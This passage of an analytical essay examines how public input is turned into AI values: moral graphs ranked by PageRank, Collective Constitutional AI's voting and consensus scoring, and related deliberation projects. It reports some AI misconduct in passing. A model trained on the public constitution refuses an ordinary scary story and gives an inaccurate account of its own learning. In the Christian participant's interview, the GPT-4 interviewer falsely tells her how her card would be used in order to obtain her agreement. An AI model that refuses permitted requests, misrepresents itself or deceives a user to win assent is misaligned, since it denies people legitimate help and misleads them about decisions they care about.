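Klingefjord and colleagues say that drawing an arrow requires a majority of participants to agree that one value is wiser than the other in that context. The Meaning Alignment Institute described a stricter rule in October 2023. It discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought the arrow should point the other way, or if the answers had high entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread over the available options. Entropy is zero when everybody gives the same answer. With four options, it reaches its maximum of two bits when each option gets a quarter of the answers.

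Suppose fifteen people judge a story: eight see a gain in wisdom, one sees a loss, three think the two values are unrelated, and three are unsure. The arrow stays under the majority rule because eight is more than half. It would probably also pass the first of the stricter tests, since only one person thinks it points the wrong way. But its entropy is about 1.7 bits, not far below the maximum, so the second test would very likely remove it. If thirteen had seen a gain, one had seen a loss and one had been unsure, the entropy would be about 0.7 bits. Neither the paper nor the post gives the cut-off or the number of votes an arrow needs, though the post refers readers to the project's code for the details.

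The post also lists four possible answers, including one for values that are unrelated or run in parallel, while the paper lists only yes, no and not sure. Someone who thinks a story describes a shift in focus would naturally choose the answer missing from the paper. For example, a participant who believes that children need both discipline and curiosity can say so with the post's answers, but with the paper's must either deny that the narrator learned anything or claim to be unsure.

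Whichever rule the team applied, each arrow is based on few votes. Five hundred people judging three stories each produce at most 1,500 votes, and the graph has 100 arrows, so each arrow gets at most 15 votes on average. The average is lower if anyone dropped out early or if any votes went to pairs that didn't end up with an arrow.

Fifteen votes can show a consensus, but they can't reliably show a modest majority. If ten of fifteen people vote yes, the share of yes votes in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Even if the population were evenly split, fifteen voters would produce a yes majority half the time. The stricter rule matters because an arrow that nearly everyone agreed on doesn't have this problem.

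According to the October post, 71 possible arrows had enough votes for the team to consider, and the team dropped two as contested, leaving at most 69. The paper reports 100 arrows from what appears to be the same trial. A looser rule or a lower minimum number of votes could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't mention a change.

### Ranking values that nobody compared

The arrows in a moral graph don't always make it obvious which value a model should follow in a context. Klingefjord and colleagues pick the winning value for each context with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders invented to rank web pages by the links between them. They would then train a model to express that value in that context.

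PageRank can be pictured as a walk through the graph. A walker starts at a random card. At each step they usually follow an arrow to a wiser card, but sometimes they jump to a random card instead. If no arrow leads away from their card, they always jump. A card's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run. The probability of following an arrow is called the damping factor, and it is usually 0.85.

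The October post describes a chain of values. ChatGPT often answered hard questions with a bulleted list of viewpoints (B). Participants thought it wiser to help people find mentors or explore the options (A), and wiser still to help them think critically about the different perspectives (D). Suppose the graph contains only these three cards and two arrows, from B to A and from A to D, and nobody has compared B with D.

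Each card receives the same share, *t*, of the walker's random jumps. No arrow leads to B, so its score is just *t*. A gets *t* plus 0.85 times B's score, or 1.85*t*. D gets *t* plus 0.85 times A's score, or about 2.57*t*. The three scores must add up to 1, so *t* is about 0.18.

| Value | Arrows received | Score with damping 0.85 | Score with damping 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, a list of viewpoints | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
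| A, mentors and exploration | 1 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| D, critical thinking | 1 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

If we only counted arrows, A and D would tie. PageRank puts D first because its arrow comes from a card that has itself received one. The people who preferred A to B therefore also raised D's score, even though they may never have seen D. The last column shows that a lower damping factor weakens this effect, because the walker jumps away sooner and follows fewer long chains of arrows.

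The researchers compare this to filling an unusual job. Asking each person for the best candidate they know, and then following the referrals, would be better than asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate. The Meaning Alignment Institute made the same case in its August plan with three imaginary participants. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Since Alice trusts Betty's judgment on this question, it seems fair to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too.

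This argument is good when Betty compares Carla's value with one she holds herself. In the trial, though, the people who judged the move from A to D were whichever participants happened to receive that story. They didn't have to hold A, or even think much of it. Alice's vote for A over B is some evidence about the value on Betty's card, but it gives those participants no special authority on what is wiser than A.

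Ranking by chains also assumes that wisdom is transitive, meaning that if A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, then D is wiser than B. This is plausible for one person with settled views, but it can fail for groups, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one voter ranks A above B above D, a second ranks B above D above A, and a third ranks D above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer D to A, and two prefer B to D. If the project collected votes on only the first two pairs, PageRank would put D at the top and B at the bottom, even though most voters prefer B to D.

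Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the assumption in a footnote. They write that it seems to hold for at least one step, based on a follow-up question to participants, and that it needs more research. They also found only one small cycle in the graph and left its arrows out of the ranking. That is mildly reassuring, but a cycle can't show up among pairs nobody has voted on, and the graph has only 100 arrows for the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 cards. Many of those pairs, though, belong to different scenarios, and nobody would want to compare them.

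PageRank can also rank two values in the opposite order from the voters' direct comparison, which is awkward for a measure of wisdom. Suppose seven different cards, rather than one, point to A, and a single arrow still leads from A to D. A's score is now 6.95*t* and D's is 6.91*t*, so A wins even though voters compared the two directly and judged D wiser. A card's score depends both on its place at the end of a chain and on the number of cards it beats, so a value that beats enough cards can win without being the wisest by the voters' own account.

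The August plan made this choice explicit by proposing an adjustable setting for how far up the "wisdom gradient" to look for winners. Counting only direct votes would give the most democratic legitimacy. Going further up could produce a model wiser than most people would vote for, but also further from anything they said. The damping factor involves a similar trade-off, but less visibly.

### The theory in 2025

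In December 2025, the three researchers who wrote the moral graph paper returned to the theory in *Full-Stack Alignment*, with nearly thirty co-authors, including Iason Gabriel. Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, with what people value. They argue that this requires "thick" models of value, which take a position on how values are structured without deciding which values people should have. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say with them.

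They argue partly against economists and engineers who represent what people want as a ranking of preferences. A ranking records that someone puts one thing above another, but not why. It can show that a society stopped accepting slavery, but not that this was progress. They make a similar complaint about constitutions and other plain text. A principle such as "The AI should be fun", which came out of Collective Constitutional AI, doesn't specify what fun requires or when something else matters more.

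One of the ways a thick model can restrict what counts as a value is to require that a new value be a "stepwise, demonstrable improvement" over another, and this is the restriction relevant to the moral graph. The criteria for improvement are again Taylor's epistemic gain and Chang's more comprehensive value. Edelman and colleagues add that the new value must be an improvement from the perspective of the person who holds the value, or of the moral community.

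The restatement drops the condition that a person no longer needs the old value. That makes an arrow from discipline to curiosity easier to defend, since a parent can learn from thinking about curiosity and still value discipline. But if the old value may still be needed, training a model on the highest-ranked value in each context could omit something important, and the graph would have to record which parts of the old value the new one doesn't cover. The restatement also appeals to the perspective of the person who holds the value, which takes it further from the trial, where that person was fictional.

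Edelman and colleagues also want their theory to distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from those that result from pressure or manipulation. The 2023 votes aren't well suited to this. Their evidence on moral graphs is still the original trial, retold as a case study, and they describe thick models in general as mostly theoretical so far. One open question they list is how to tell whether an AI that helps someone think through a decision about values is giving genuine moral assistance or subtly manipulating them.

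## How public statements become a constitution

In Collective Constitutional AI, participants vote on one another's rules, and researchers turn the rules with the broadest support into a constitution. The process uses no interviewer or stories about personal growth, and nobody judges whether one rule is wiser than another. If the result is more considered than ordinary survey answers, the reason must be what participants read before they vote or how the researchers choose among the rules afterwards.

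### From 1,127 statements to 275

Huang and colleagues screened people for familiarity with generative AI, so the bus driver might not have qualified. Participants had to have discussed generative AI in the past month and read about it in the past four months.

The researchers started the list of rules with 21 statements of their own, because people in earlier trials without examples hadn't known what to write. Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's in-house constitution. Some of the others were deliberately controversial, such as one about protecting free speech even when the content is harmful.

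Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since 275 statements survived moderation and only the first voters were likely to see mostly seeds. But a comparison of their lists suggests a larger influence, because at least nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in the finished constitution, including five of the seven from Anthropic. The seed against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty appears almost word for word. The researchers report that about half the concepts in the public constitution overlap with Anthropic's, and one of their examples, a principle on human rights, is itself a seed. Part of this overlap therefore consists of ideas that Anthropic supplied and the public approved. The approval is still informative, because voters could reject seeds. They split over two, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty first.

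Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a rule, a requirement meant to reduce duplicates and nonsense. The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the submissions by criteria set in advance and removed about three quarters of the 1,127 statements. These were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that training on a constitution could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

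Some of the published figures don't match. The average of 34 votes per person should be about 38. In one place, the paper says participants submitted 275 statements, but that is the number left after moderation. Its two opinion groups have 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, although there were only 1,002 participants. Huang and colleagues explain in their blog post that the picture of the groups uses data from before they removed invalid participants, which probably accounts for the difference. These discrepancies don't affect the method, but anyone reusing the numbers should check the published data.

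### Group-aware consensus

Polis groups participants by how they vote. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method, to reduce each person's votes to a point on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the participants into groups, in this case two.

The researchers selected rules by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies a statement's estimated agreement rates across the opinion groups. For a statement *s* and groups A and B:

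GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

A score of 1 means that everyone in both groups agrees, and a score of 0 means that nobody in at least one group does. The rules' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, and the cut-off was 0.723. The rules in this table are invented, and the overall figure assumes that the groups have 708 and 386 members.

| Rule | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall agreement | Score | Included? |
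|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.72 | No, just under |
| Second | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | No |
| Third | 86% | 85% | 86% | 0.73 | Yes |

The second rule is the most popular, but it fails because three in ten members of the smaller group don't agree with it. Huang and colleagues chose a score that excludes such rules partly to protect people from a "tyranny of the majority". Under simple majority voting, the larger group could have written the constitution by itself.

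The researchers set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted a document of similar length and density because they knew training worked with one, and they acknowledge that there was no single correct threshold. This was a sensible engineering decision, but if Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the researchers would have included more of the public's rules.

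The scores near the cut-off are also too uncertain to justify three decimal places. If all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received an average of about 139, perhaps 90 from the larger group and 50 from the smaller. With that many votes, the first rule's true score could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.83. Such a score is still much more reliable than an arrow in the moral graph, which has at most 15 votes on average, but chance will have decided whether some borderline statements survived.

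A vote of "Pass / Unsure" lowers the score as much as a vote against, because the formula counts only agreement. Someone who thinks hard about a rule and decides it depends on the circumstances has the same effect on the score as someone who rejects it.

### From statements to instructions

Three researchers then merged similar statements, working independently and settling their differences by discussion. For example, they combined "AI should be easily understandable" with a request for clear and concise answers, and turned six statements about harm into three. The finished constitution has 75 principles.

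Huang and colleagues merged duplicate statements so that an idea wouldn't count extra just because several people had submitted it independently. In the blog post, they admit that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that they aren't sure they made the right choice. Anthropic's own constitution has a lot of repetition, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

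Finally, the researchers had to turn the statements into instructions for the grader model. They tried to change as little as possible, but even small changes can alter the meaning. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass". The moderators expanded this to "The AI should never sexually harass users", and the finished principle was to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This shifted the rule from the AI's conduct to how users see that conduct. The two usually coincide, and a grader may need something it can estimate, but nobody voted on the final version.

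### What could make the votes considered

Anyone who casts 40 votes reads up to 40 rules, many of which would not have occurred to them. This is an advantage over answering a survey question without preparation. A participant who had thought only about politeness might read a rule about making the AI accessible to people with disabilities and realise that accessibility matters. Such a rule reached the public constitution, and it is the project's best example of the public raising a consideration the developers had missed, since Anthropic's employees had written nothing specific about accessibility.

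But participants don't have to reflect on what they read, and they can vote without giving a reason. Someone who disagrees with a rule can't tell its author why, the author can't reply or improve the wording, and there is no second round in which people reconsider their votes. Group-aware consensus can't make up for this, because it measures how widely people support a rule and not how well they have thought about it, so a rule that everyone agreed with out of habit would get a perfect score.

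Participants also didn't see how their rules would change a chatbot's behaviour. One principle favours the response that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on the public constitution for a very scary story about death, it apologised and declined. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution began a story about a girl alone in her house at night. Some voters may well have wanted the refusal, but others probably meant that a chatbot shouldn't frighten people who haven't asked to be scared.

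Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that its creators were constantly training it and that more data made it smarter. The other model answered, more accurately, that it couldn't learn or improve over time by itself. Whoever proposed the principle presumably wanted an AI that improves, but a grader that sees just two pieces of text can reward only the appearance of improvement. Here, that worked against the many public principles about honesty.

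The researchers picked these two examples because they separated the models, so the examples don't show how often this happens. They do illustrate why facts matter for a considered judgment. Huang and colleagues say they could have given participants examples of model behaviour to connect abstract principles with their results. They also recommend more time for deliberation in communities with little experience of AI, where they expect it to help with inclusiveness. For participants in general, they suggest discussion in place of isolated statements and votes, but don't say how much.

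### What the trained models show

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less bias in all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The improvement was largest for disability and physical appearance. The blog post describes the overall difference as clear but small.

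| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores, also used in chess, are calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, here between the models' answers. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. The difference in harmlessness is only just significant according to the paper, but not significant according to the blog post. The paper's table also labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, and the text once describes the gap as one in helpfulness. It is best to treat the two models as about equally harmless.

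None of these results bears much on wisdom. Less stereotyping is good, but the researchers suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the large improvement on disability, and a single Anthropic employee could have added such a principle in an afternoon. The experiment can show that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that public participation produced the better parts of the constitution, let alone that participants had thought carefully. To test the effect of careful thought, the researchers would need a second public constitution, written by similar people with more or less opportunity to reflect.

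Equal scores in mathematics are even weaker evidence about principles, because a model with poor principles can still be good at arithmetic. Benchmark scores may also depend little on what a constitution contains. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, cut an existing constitution from 58 principles to 15, and the model they trained on the shorter version still did well on safety, reasoning and mathematics.

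They also found that trained models followed negatively worded principles well but struggled with positive ones. More than half of the public constitution's principles are positive. If the same is true of the larger models Anthropic trains, much of what the public asked for may not have affected the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues couldn't check, because they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which they call a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those prompts.

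In a test of political opinions, the public model's answers resembled those of Americans across the political spectrum less than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. People can want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves, so a low score on this test is not evidence against the principles.

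### The complaint about vagueness

Klingefjord and colleagues object that statements that win this kind of vote are "often vague or vapid". Their example is the public constitution's fourth principle, which is to choose the response with the most good qualities. They also note that a list of principles doesn't specify which one applies in a given situation.

Klingefjord and colleagues' complaint is partly unfair. They list six statements they say the project identified as shared values, as evidence that it finds agreement on arbitrary comments. One of these, that the AI should not give advice, is on Huang and colleagues' list of statements excluded for low agreement. Another, about rectifying historical injustices, is a seed statement with no counterpart among the 75 principles. "The AI should be fun", which *Full-Stack Alignment* later repeated, isn't among the principles either. Only the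 statement about remaining unbiased and keeping to proven facts has a traceable link to the finished document. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the vagueness with a conversation about a child's medication, but the principles they show alongside it come from Anthropic's in-house constitution.

Some public principles are quite specific, and at least as usable as "Igniting Curiosity". Under these principles, the grader should favour a response that asks for clarification when the question is unclear, identifies itself as coming from an AI, or resists a user who claims the normal rules are suspended.

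But the complaint is right about many others, including those that favour the "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable" response. The selection method encourages such rules because hardly anyone votes against good qualities, whereas a rule with a real trade-off gives each group something to dislike. Huang and colleagues take the low level of disagreement as a sign of common ground. Their polarization index, which is 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree, has a median of 0.25. A rule with 85% in favour and 10% against would have that score. Some of this agreement must be real common ground, but people also agree easily on rules that don't settle anything.

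Vague principles become a problem in training, when a grader model has to apply them. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) use the same fourth principle in *Chain of Alignment* to argue that deciding which response has the most good qualities is itself a value judgment, which the public leaves to the model. When principles conflict, the model also has to choose between them, for example when one favours going along with a user's questions "without filter" and another forbids advice on breaking the law. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and didn't give more weight to principles people might care about more.

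### Designs that add a step

Several other projects let someone improve the first answers before a final vote, or at least ask participants for more than agreement.

The collective dialogues in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) come closest to Collective Constitutional AI. Participants read background material on an issue such as medical advice from chatbots, then spend a few minutes on each open-ended question, answering it and voting on other people's answers. Software estimates how everyone would have voted on the answers they didn't see. The organisers then score each answer by its level of agreement in the demographic group that likes it least, and look for high scores. An answer with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in another scores 0.8, whereas multiplying the two would give 0.72.

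GPT-4 turns the best-supported answers into a draft policy, and experts suggest corrections. Members of the public in a further sample then comment on the revised draft and give reasons for and against it, after which the organisers revise it again. Finally, a larger sample votes. The process takes two weeks and costs about $10,000. In three trials, 75% to 81% of participants supported the result. Konya and colleagues claim that their policies reflect "informed public will". They treat quality as a separate matter that depends on experts, which is more careful than inferring it from public support. Klingefjord and colleagues object that choosing the experts in advance leaves out people whose expertise nobody has recognised yet.

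One set of results shows why the distinction is needed. The organisers asked how an AI should handle vaccine questions on which medical opinion is divided. An estimated 55% agreed that it should rely on sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control. The same share agreed with an answer opposing vaccination until proper human studies have taken place, although vaccines go through human trials before approval. The level of agreement didn't distinguish the two answers, even among people who had just read background material. But neither answer had enough support to count as a consensus.

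*Chain of Alignment* goes further by asking the public only about goals. People can reliably say that they want a chatbot to keep a user in a health crisis alive, but they may be wrong about which answer would do that. The researchers therefore collected objectives for mental health conversations from about 300 people, and seven mental health experts reworked them in a two-hour workshop. About 300 other people voted on the revised objectives. The experts then wrote rules they expected to achieve the approved objectives.

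Support for the sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, compared with 76% for an earlier mental health policy from the collective dialogues. Konya and colleagues suspect, probably rightly, that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. The design would help with the discipline and curiosity story from the moral graph, where people voted on a largely factual question about motivation. But only the experts took part in the two hours of discussion. The researchers call public support an imperfect measure of public will, and suggest asking people, after more extensive deliberation, how much time they would give to an objective.

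The Habermas Machine gives participants more to do. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and the members rank them. They then write criticisms of the winning statement, the model revises it, and they vote again. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

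This process comes much closer to deliberation than Polis does, because people give reasons and then see how those reasons were used. An objection can change the text, whereas in Polis it would only lower a score. Still, the members never argue directly with each other, and the researchers claim only that the process finds common ground. That doesn't make the result wiser, since a group can become less divided by moving towards a worse answer.

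In 2025, OpenAI asked participants to rank possible answers to difficult prompts and explain their choices, as part of an exercise on its Model Spec. Judging actual answers avoids the problem of the "least scary" rule, because people can see what they are choosing. OpenAI alone decided which of the participants' disagreements with the Spec should lead to changes. Participants didn't discuss their reasons with one another or vote on the revised text.

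| Project | Who revises what | What the public contributes | What the project claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers merge and reword rules | About 40 votes, optional rules | A model closer to public preferences |
| Collective dialogues | Organisers revise a policy after expert and public comments | Written answers and votes, a few minutes per question | Informed public will |
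| Chain of Alignment | Experts revise objectives for two hours | Ideas from one sample, votes from another | Objectives with near-unanimous support |
| Habermas Machine | A language model revises a group statement | An opinion, a criticism and rankings for each question | Common ground and less division |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise | OpenAI revises its own document | Rankings of answers, with reasons | Broad agreement with the Spec |

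Most of these projects revise the text but ask the public for its views only once. Only the Habermas Machine takes the same people through a second round. Adding such a round to Collective Constitutional AI would be fairly simple. Participants could vote, see examples of how the leading rules affect a chatbot, exchange reasons, and vote again.

A comparison group would help too, since people's answers can shift between two votes for reasons other than discussion. Researchers at Stanford used this design for a deliberation on Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for instance in employment and housing. They compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67. For a chatbot constitution, the comparison would show whether discussion changes which rules win. If the same 95 ideas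 won, the extra time would have made little difference to the constitution.

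## What participants' endorsement shows

After the sessions, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants in the moral graph project what they thought of it, and most were very pleased. One could argue from their approval that the values on the cards are better considered than whatever participants first typed. That argument has three premises: participants say the output represents them, such reports are accurate, and a value is better considered than its owner's first answer if a card captures it accurately and its owner still endorses it after the process.

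The researchers use the survey mainly as evidence of legitimacy, and that use doesn't depend on the last premise. But the Meaning Alignment Institute claimed in its October 2023 post that people endorsed the cards as "representing what they care about even more than their prior responses". If so, the interview improved on their initial opinions in at least one way.

### The survey answers

| Share who agreed | What the question was about |
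|---|---|
| 89.1% | Whether they felt well represented; the wording was apparently "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" |
| 95% | Whether the card they had after merging represented them well |
| 89% | Whether their value had a fair position in the finished graph |
| 71% | Whether the process clarified their thinking |
| 70.3% | Whether they learned something about other people's values |
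| 75.2% | Whether they gained respect for the other participants |

The main questions used a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as agreement.

It seems well established that participants felt represented, even those who began with a slogan. A language model rated how ideological each person's first message was, and Klingefjord and colleagues found no correlation between this rating and how well people thought their values had come across. The Meaning Alignment Institute's summary slightly overstates the result about respect by describing it as respect for people "across the political divide". The question concerned other participants in general, and the cards printed in the paper don't mention anyone's party.

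The researchers don't describe asking participants to compare the card with their first message. That comparison is needed to support the claim that the cards represent people better than their earlier answers.

### The two Polis studies

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, using samples equivalent to their own. One repeated Collective Constitutional AI with 25 seed statements, although Huang and colleagues list only 21. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl considering an abortion, and used 25 first replies from the moral graph interviews as seeds. The moral graph scored higher than Polis on every question that applied to both.

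This is useful evidence because pay, politeness and the pleasure of giving an opinion probably raised the scores in all three groups, so they can't easily explain the whole gap. The abortion exercise also makes it less likely that people simply prefer discussing a concrete case to voting on general rules.

But the comparison can't show which part of the session made the difference. Unlike Polis participants, moral graph participants had an interviewer's attention, a card about themselves, a chance to edit it, and stories to judge. The seed statements in the abortion exercise were also the kind of first reply the interview is meant to get beyond, and people may not feel well represented after voting on other people's slogans. The main question also suits the moral graph better, because it asks about values that participants "submitted", and Polis participants don't have to submit anything.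 Polis could therefore have scored lower even if its participants had thought just as hard.

A better control would be to give everyone the same interview and then show half of them a card written for a stranger. If that half felt nearly as well represented as the people shown their own cards, participants' approval would be very weak evidence that the cards were accurate.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

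The psychologist Forer gave 39 students in his introductory class a personality test that covered their hobbies, reading and secret hopes, among other things (*The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, 1949). A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Forer had taken most of them from a newsstand astrology book.

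Of the 39 students, 34 gave the sketch a 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. That is 87%, almost the same as the share of moral graph participants who felt well represented. We would hope to see a figure near 90% if the cards were accurate, but people can also give ratings this high to a description that has nothing to do with them.

Forer thought the trick worked because most of the statements were true of nearly everybody. All but one of the students accepted the statement about self-criticism, while only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic". He argued that if a statement would fit anyone, a client's agreement with it is useless as evidence that the test works. The tester needs predictions that distinguish one client from another. He also concluded that overall ratings, which the moral graph survey relied on, mislead more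 than ratings of each statement. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but still gave the test a 4.

Researchers have since replicated the effect many times, according to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research, notes that clients may praise clinicians more for vague interpretations than for accurate and specific ones, which encourages clinicians to be vague. A chatbot that revises a card until the participant is satisfied could likewise drift toward vague wording.

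People are also willing to believe flattering things a computer tells them about themselves. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then read invented predictions about how they would invest. Favourable predictions that supposedly came from an AI had a baseline validity rating of 5.1 out of 7, and unfavourable ones scored about 1.2 points lower. Values cards are nearly always favourable, since they list things a person admires.

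If the 85 cards in the graph cover all 500 participants, roughly four in five people ended up with a card that the software had first written for someone else. The 95% approval of merged cards may mean that people share more values than they realise, as the researchers believe, or that the cards are general enough to suit almost anyone.

There are two good reasons not to dismiss the cards as horoscopes. The cards come from what participants themselves said, whereas Forer ignored his students' answers. Participants were also selective, picking out only about 38% of other people's cards as wise to apply in their scenario. But they were judging whether the cards were wise, not whether the cards described them, so this doesn't settle the matter. A more direct test would be to show the bus driver five cards a week after the session and see whether he recognises his own.

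### Defending a view one never held

A card could also be specific but wrong, and its owner might still defend it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

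The survey used a magic trick to reverse some of the participants' answers. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants folded the page over. This exposed statements with the opposite meaning, while the participants' ratings stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

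Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. The researchers call this failure to notice a mismatch "choice blindness." Many participants then argued for the position they had just rejected. Three raters who didn't know the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had done so at least once.

People also missed reversals of strong opinions. The missed reversals changed their position by 4.4 points on average, and people who had chosen 1 or 9 still missed the reversal almost a third of the time. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing, though politically active people were somewhat better on the current issues. So a participant's ability to explain why a card is right is weak evidence that they held the value before reading it.

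The comparison with the moral graph has limits. Hall and colleagues deceived people about their own ratings, which people have good reason to trust. A values card is openly a chatbot's summary, and the chatbot asks for corrections. Hall and colleagues also resist concluding that people have no real attitudes, and suggest that some flexibility may be reasonable on complicated questions. But a participant checking a card has no earlier version to compare it with, so a subtle distortion may be harder to catch than a reversed sentence.

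### Pay, politeness and timing

The Meaning Alignment Institute recruited people through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Nothing suggests that they were paid more for praising the session, but people who have just been paid for an interesting 15-minute session may be inclined to speak well of it.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, a tendency called acquiescence. In the moral graph survey, agreement with any of the questions, as the researchers describe them, counts in the project's favour. Reversing the wording of half the questions would have shown how much acquiescence affected the results. The Polis exercises only partly control for politeness, because the chatbot thanks participants warmly throughout and Polis doesn't.

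Timing also matters because most of the answers came from a short survey after the session, when the conversation was fresh and people felt good about it. Other teams funded by OpenAI found that opinions often changed from one day to the next. The question about a fair position could only be asked once the graph was finished, so it presumably came later, but it didn't cover whether the card still seemed right. The size of any of these effects in the trial is unknown.

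### The interview with the Christian participant

Klingefjord and colleagues publish only one complete interview, the one that produced the "Religious Adherence" card, and it shows how much a participant's approval can hide. The woman's first message called abortion murder and told the girl to do what Jesus would want. A language model had rated that message the most ideological reply to the abortion question.

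When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she said she once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion. She remembered being scared and worried, and she felt she hadn't fully considered the outcome. Since then her faith had matured, she had stopped being pro-choice, and she now tried to think about how others would feel. Her answer is much more informative than her first message, and it supports the researchers' view that a good question can get someone to say more than a slogan.

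Hardly any of her story reached the card. "Religious Adherence" directs ChatGPT to feelings of loyalty and blessing, situations where religious beliefs guide the user's decisions, actions that align with those beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. It doesn't mention fear, other people's feelings, or how a person's views can change. The researchers consider the card a substantial reduction in ideology. It sounds calmer than her first message but is closer to that message than to her story. When the chatbot asked whether the card was accurate, she answered, "Yes exactly."

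She then objected to encouraging people of other faiths. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but she still refused. When it told her that the process was about ChatGPT's interactions "with you specifically", she agreed, but only for fellow Christians.

But the interview had begun by asking her to help figure out how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's, and the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a single model for people of all parties and cultures. A winning card would therefore guide its replies to Muslims and Buddhists too, so the chatbot got her to agree by telling her something false about the point she cared about most.

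This was probably a mistake by GPT-4 rather than a deliberate policy, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing it. A single interview, chosen for its extreme opening message, can't show how often this happened. But a survey asking whether her values expressed what she cared about would have missed the problem, since she could truthfully have said yes while believing the card applied only to Christians.

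### From an accurate card to a better opinion

Even an accurate card may record a value that its owner has long held without examining it. The 71% of participants who found the process clarifying are better evidence of improvement, because people who can state the reason behind a rule are better able to question it, though they still have to do so.

The first message is about what ChatGPT should tell the girl, while the card is about what ChatGPT should take into account. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values "despite having different views about abortion itself", so the process evidently didn't settle their disagreement. The bus driver could approve a card about finding wise mentors and still want ChatGPT to send the girl to her pastor. ChatGPT's designers would then know more about why he holds his opinion, but the opinion would be no better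 considered than before.

The researchers could easily have checked this by repeating the original question at the end of the session. If the bus driver gave a different answer and could say what had changed his mind, his approval of the process would be much stronger evidence that it works.

### Accepting someone else's value as wiser

The best defence of the survey is that participants could ask for changes to their cards until they were satisfied, which Forer's students could not. Their final approval is therefore stronger evidence than agreement with a finished text. It would be stronger still if the researchers had reported how many people asked for changes and got them. The Christian participant asked for a change but got an explanation instead.

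More impressively, many people seem to have accepted another person's value as wiser than their own. Flattery can't easily explain this, since accepting the value meant admitting that a stranger had thought of something better. Klingefjord and colleagues emphasize this result and take it as support for their hope that people could check a superintelligent AI's additions to the graph.

But the researchers describe the 89% result in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value with two neighbours from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their own was in a fair position. In an appendix, the researchers refer back to that section but say that people with a less wise value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own in 89% of cases. These claims differ because a participant could think their value's position was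 fair and still prefer it to the winning value.

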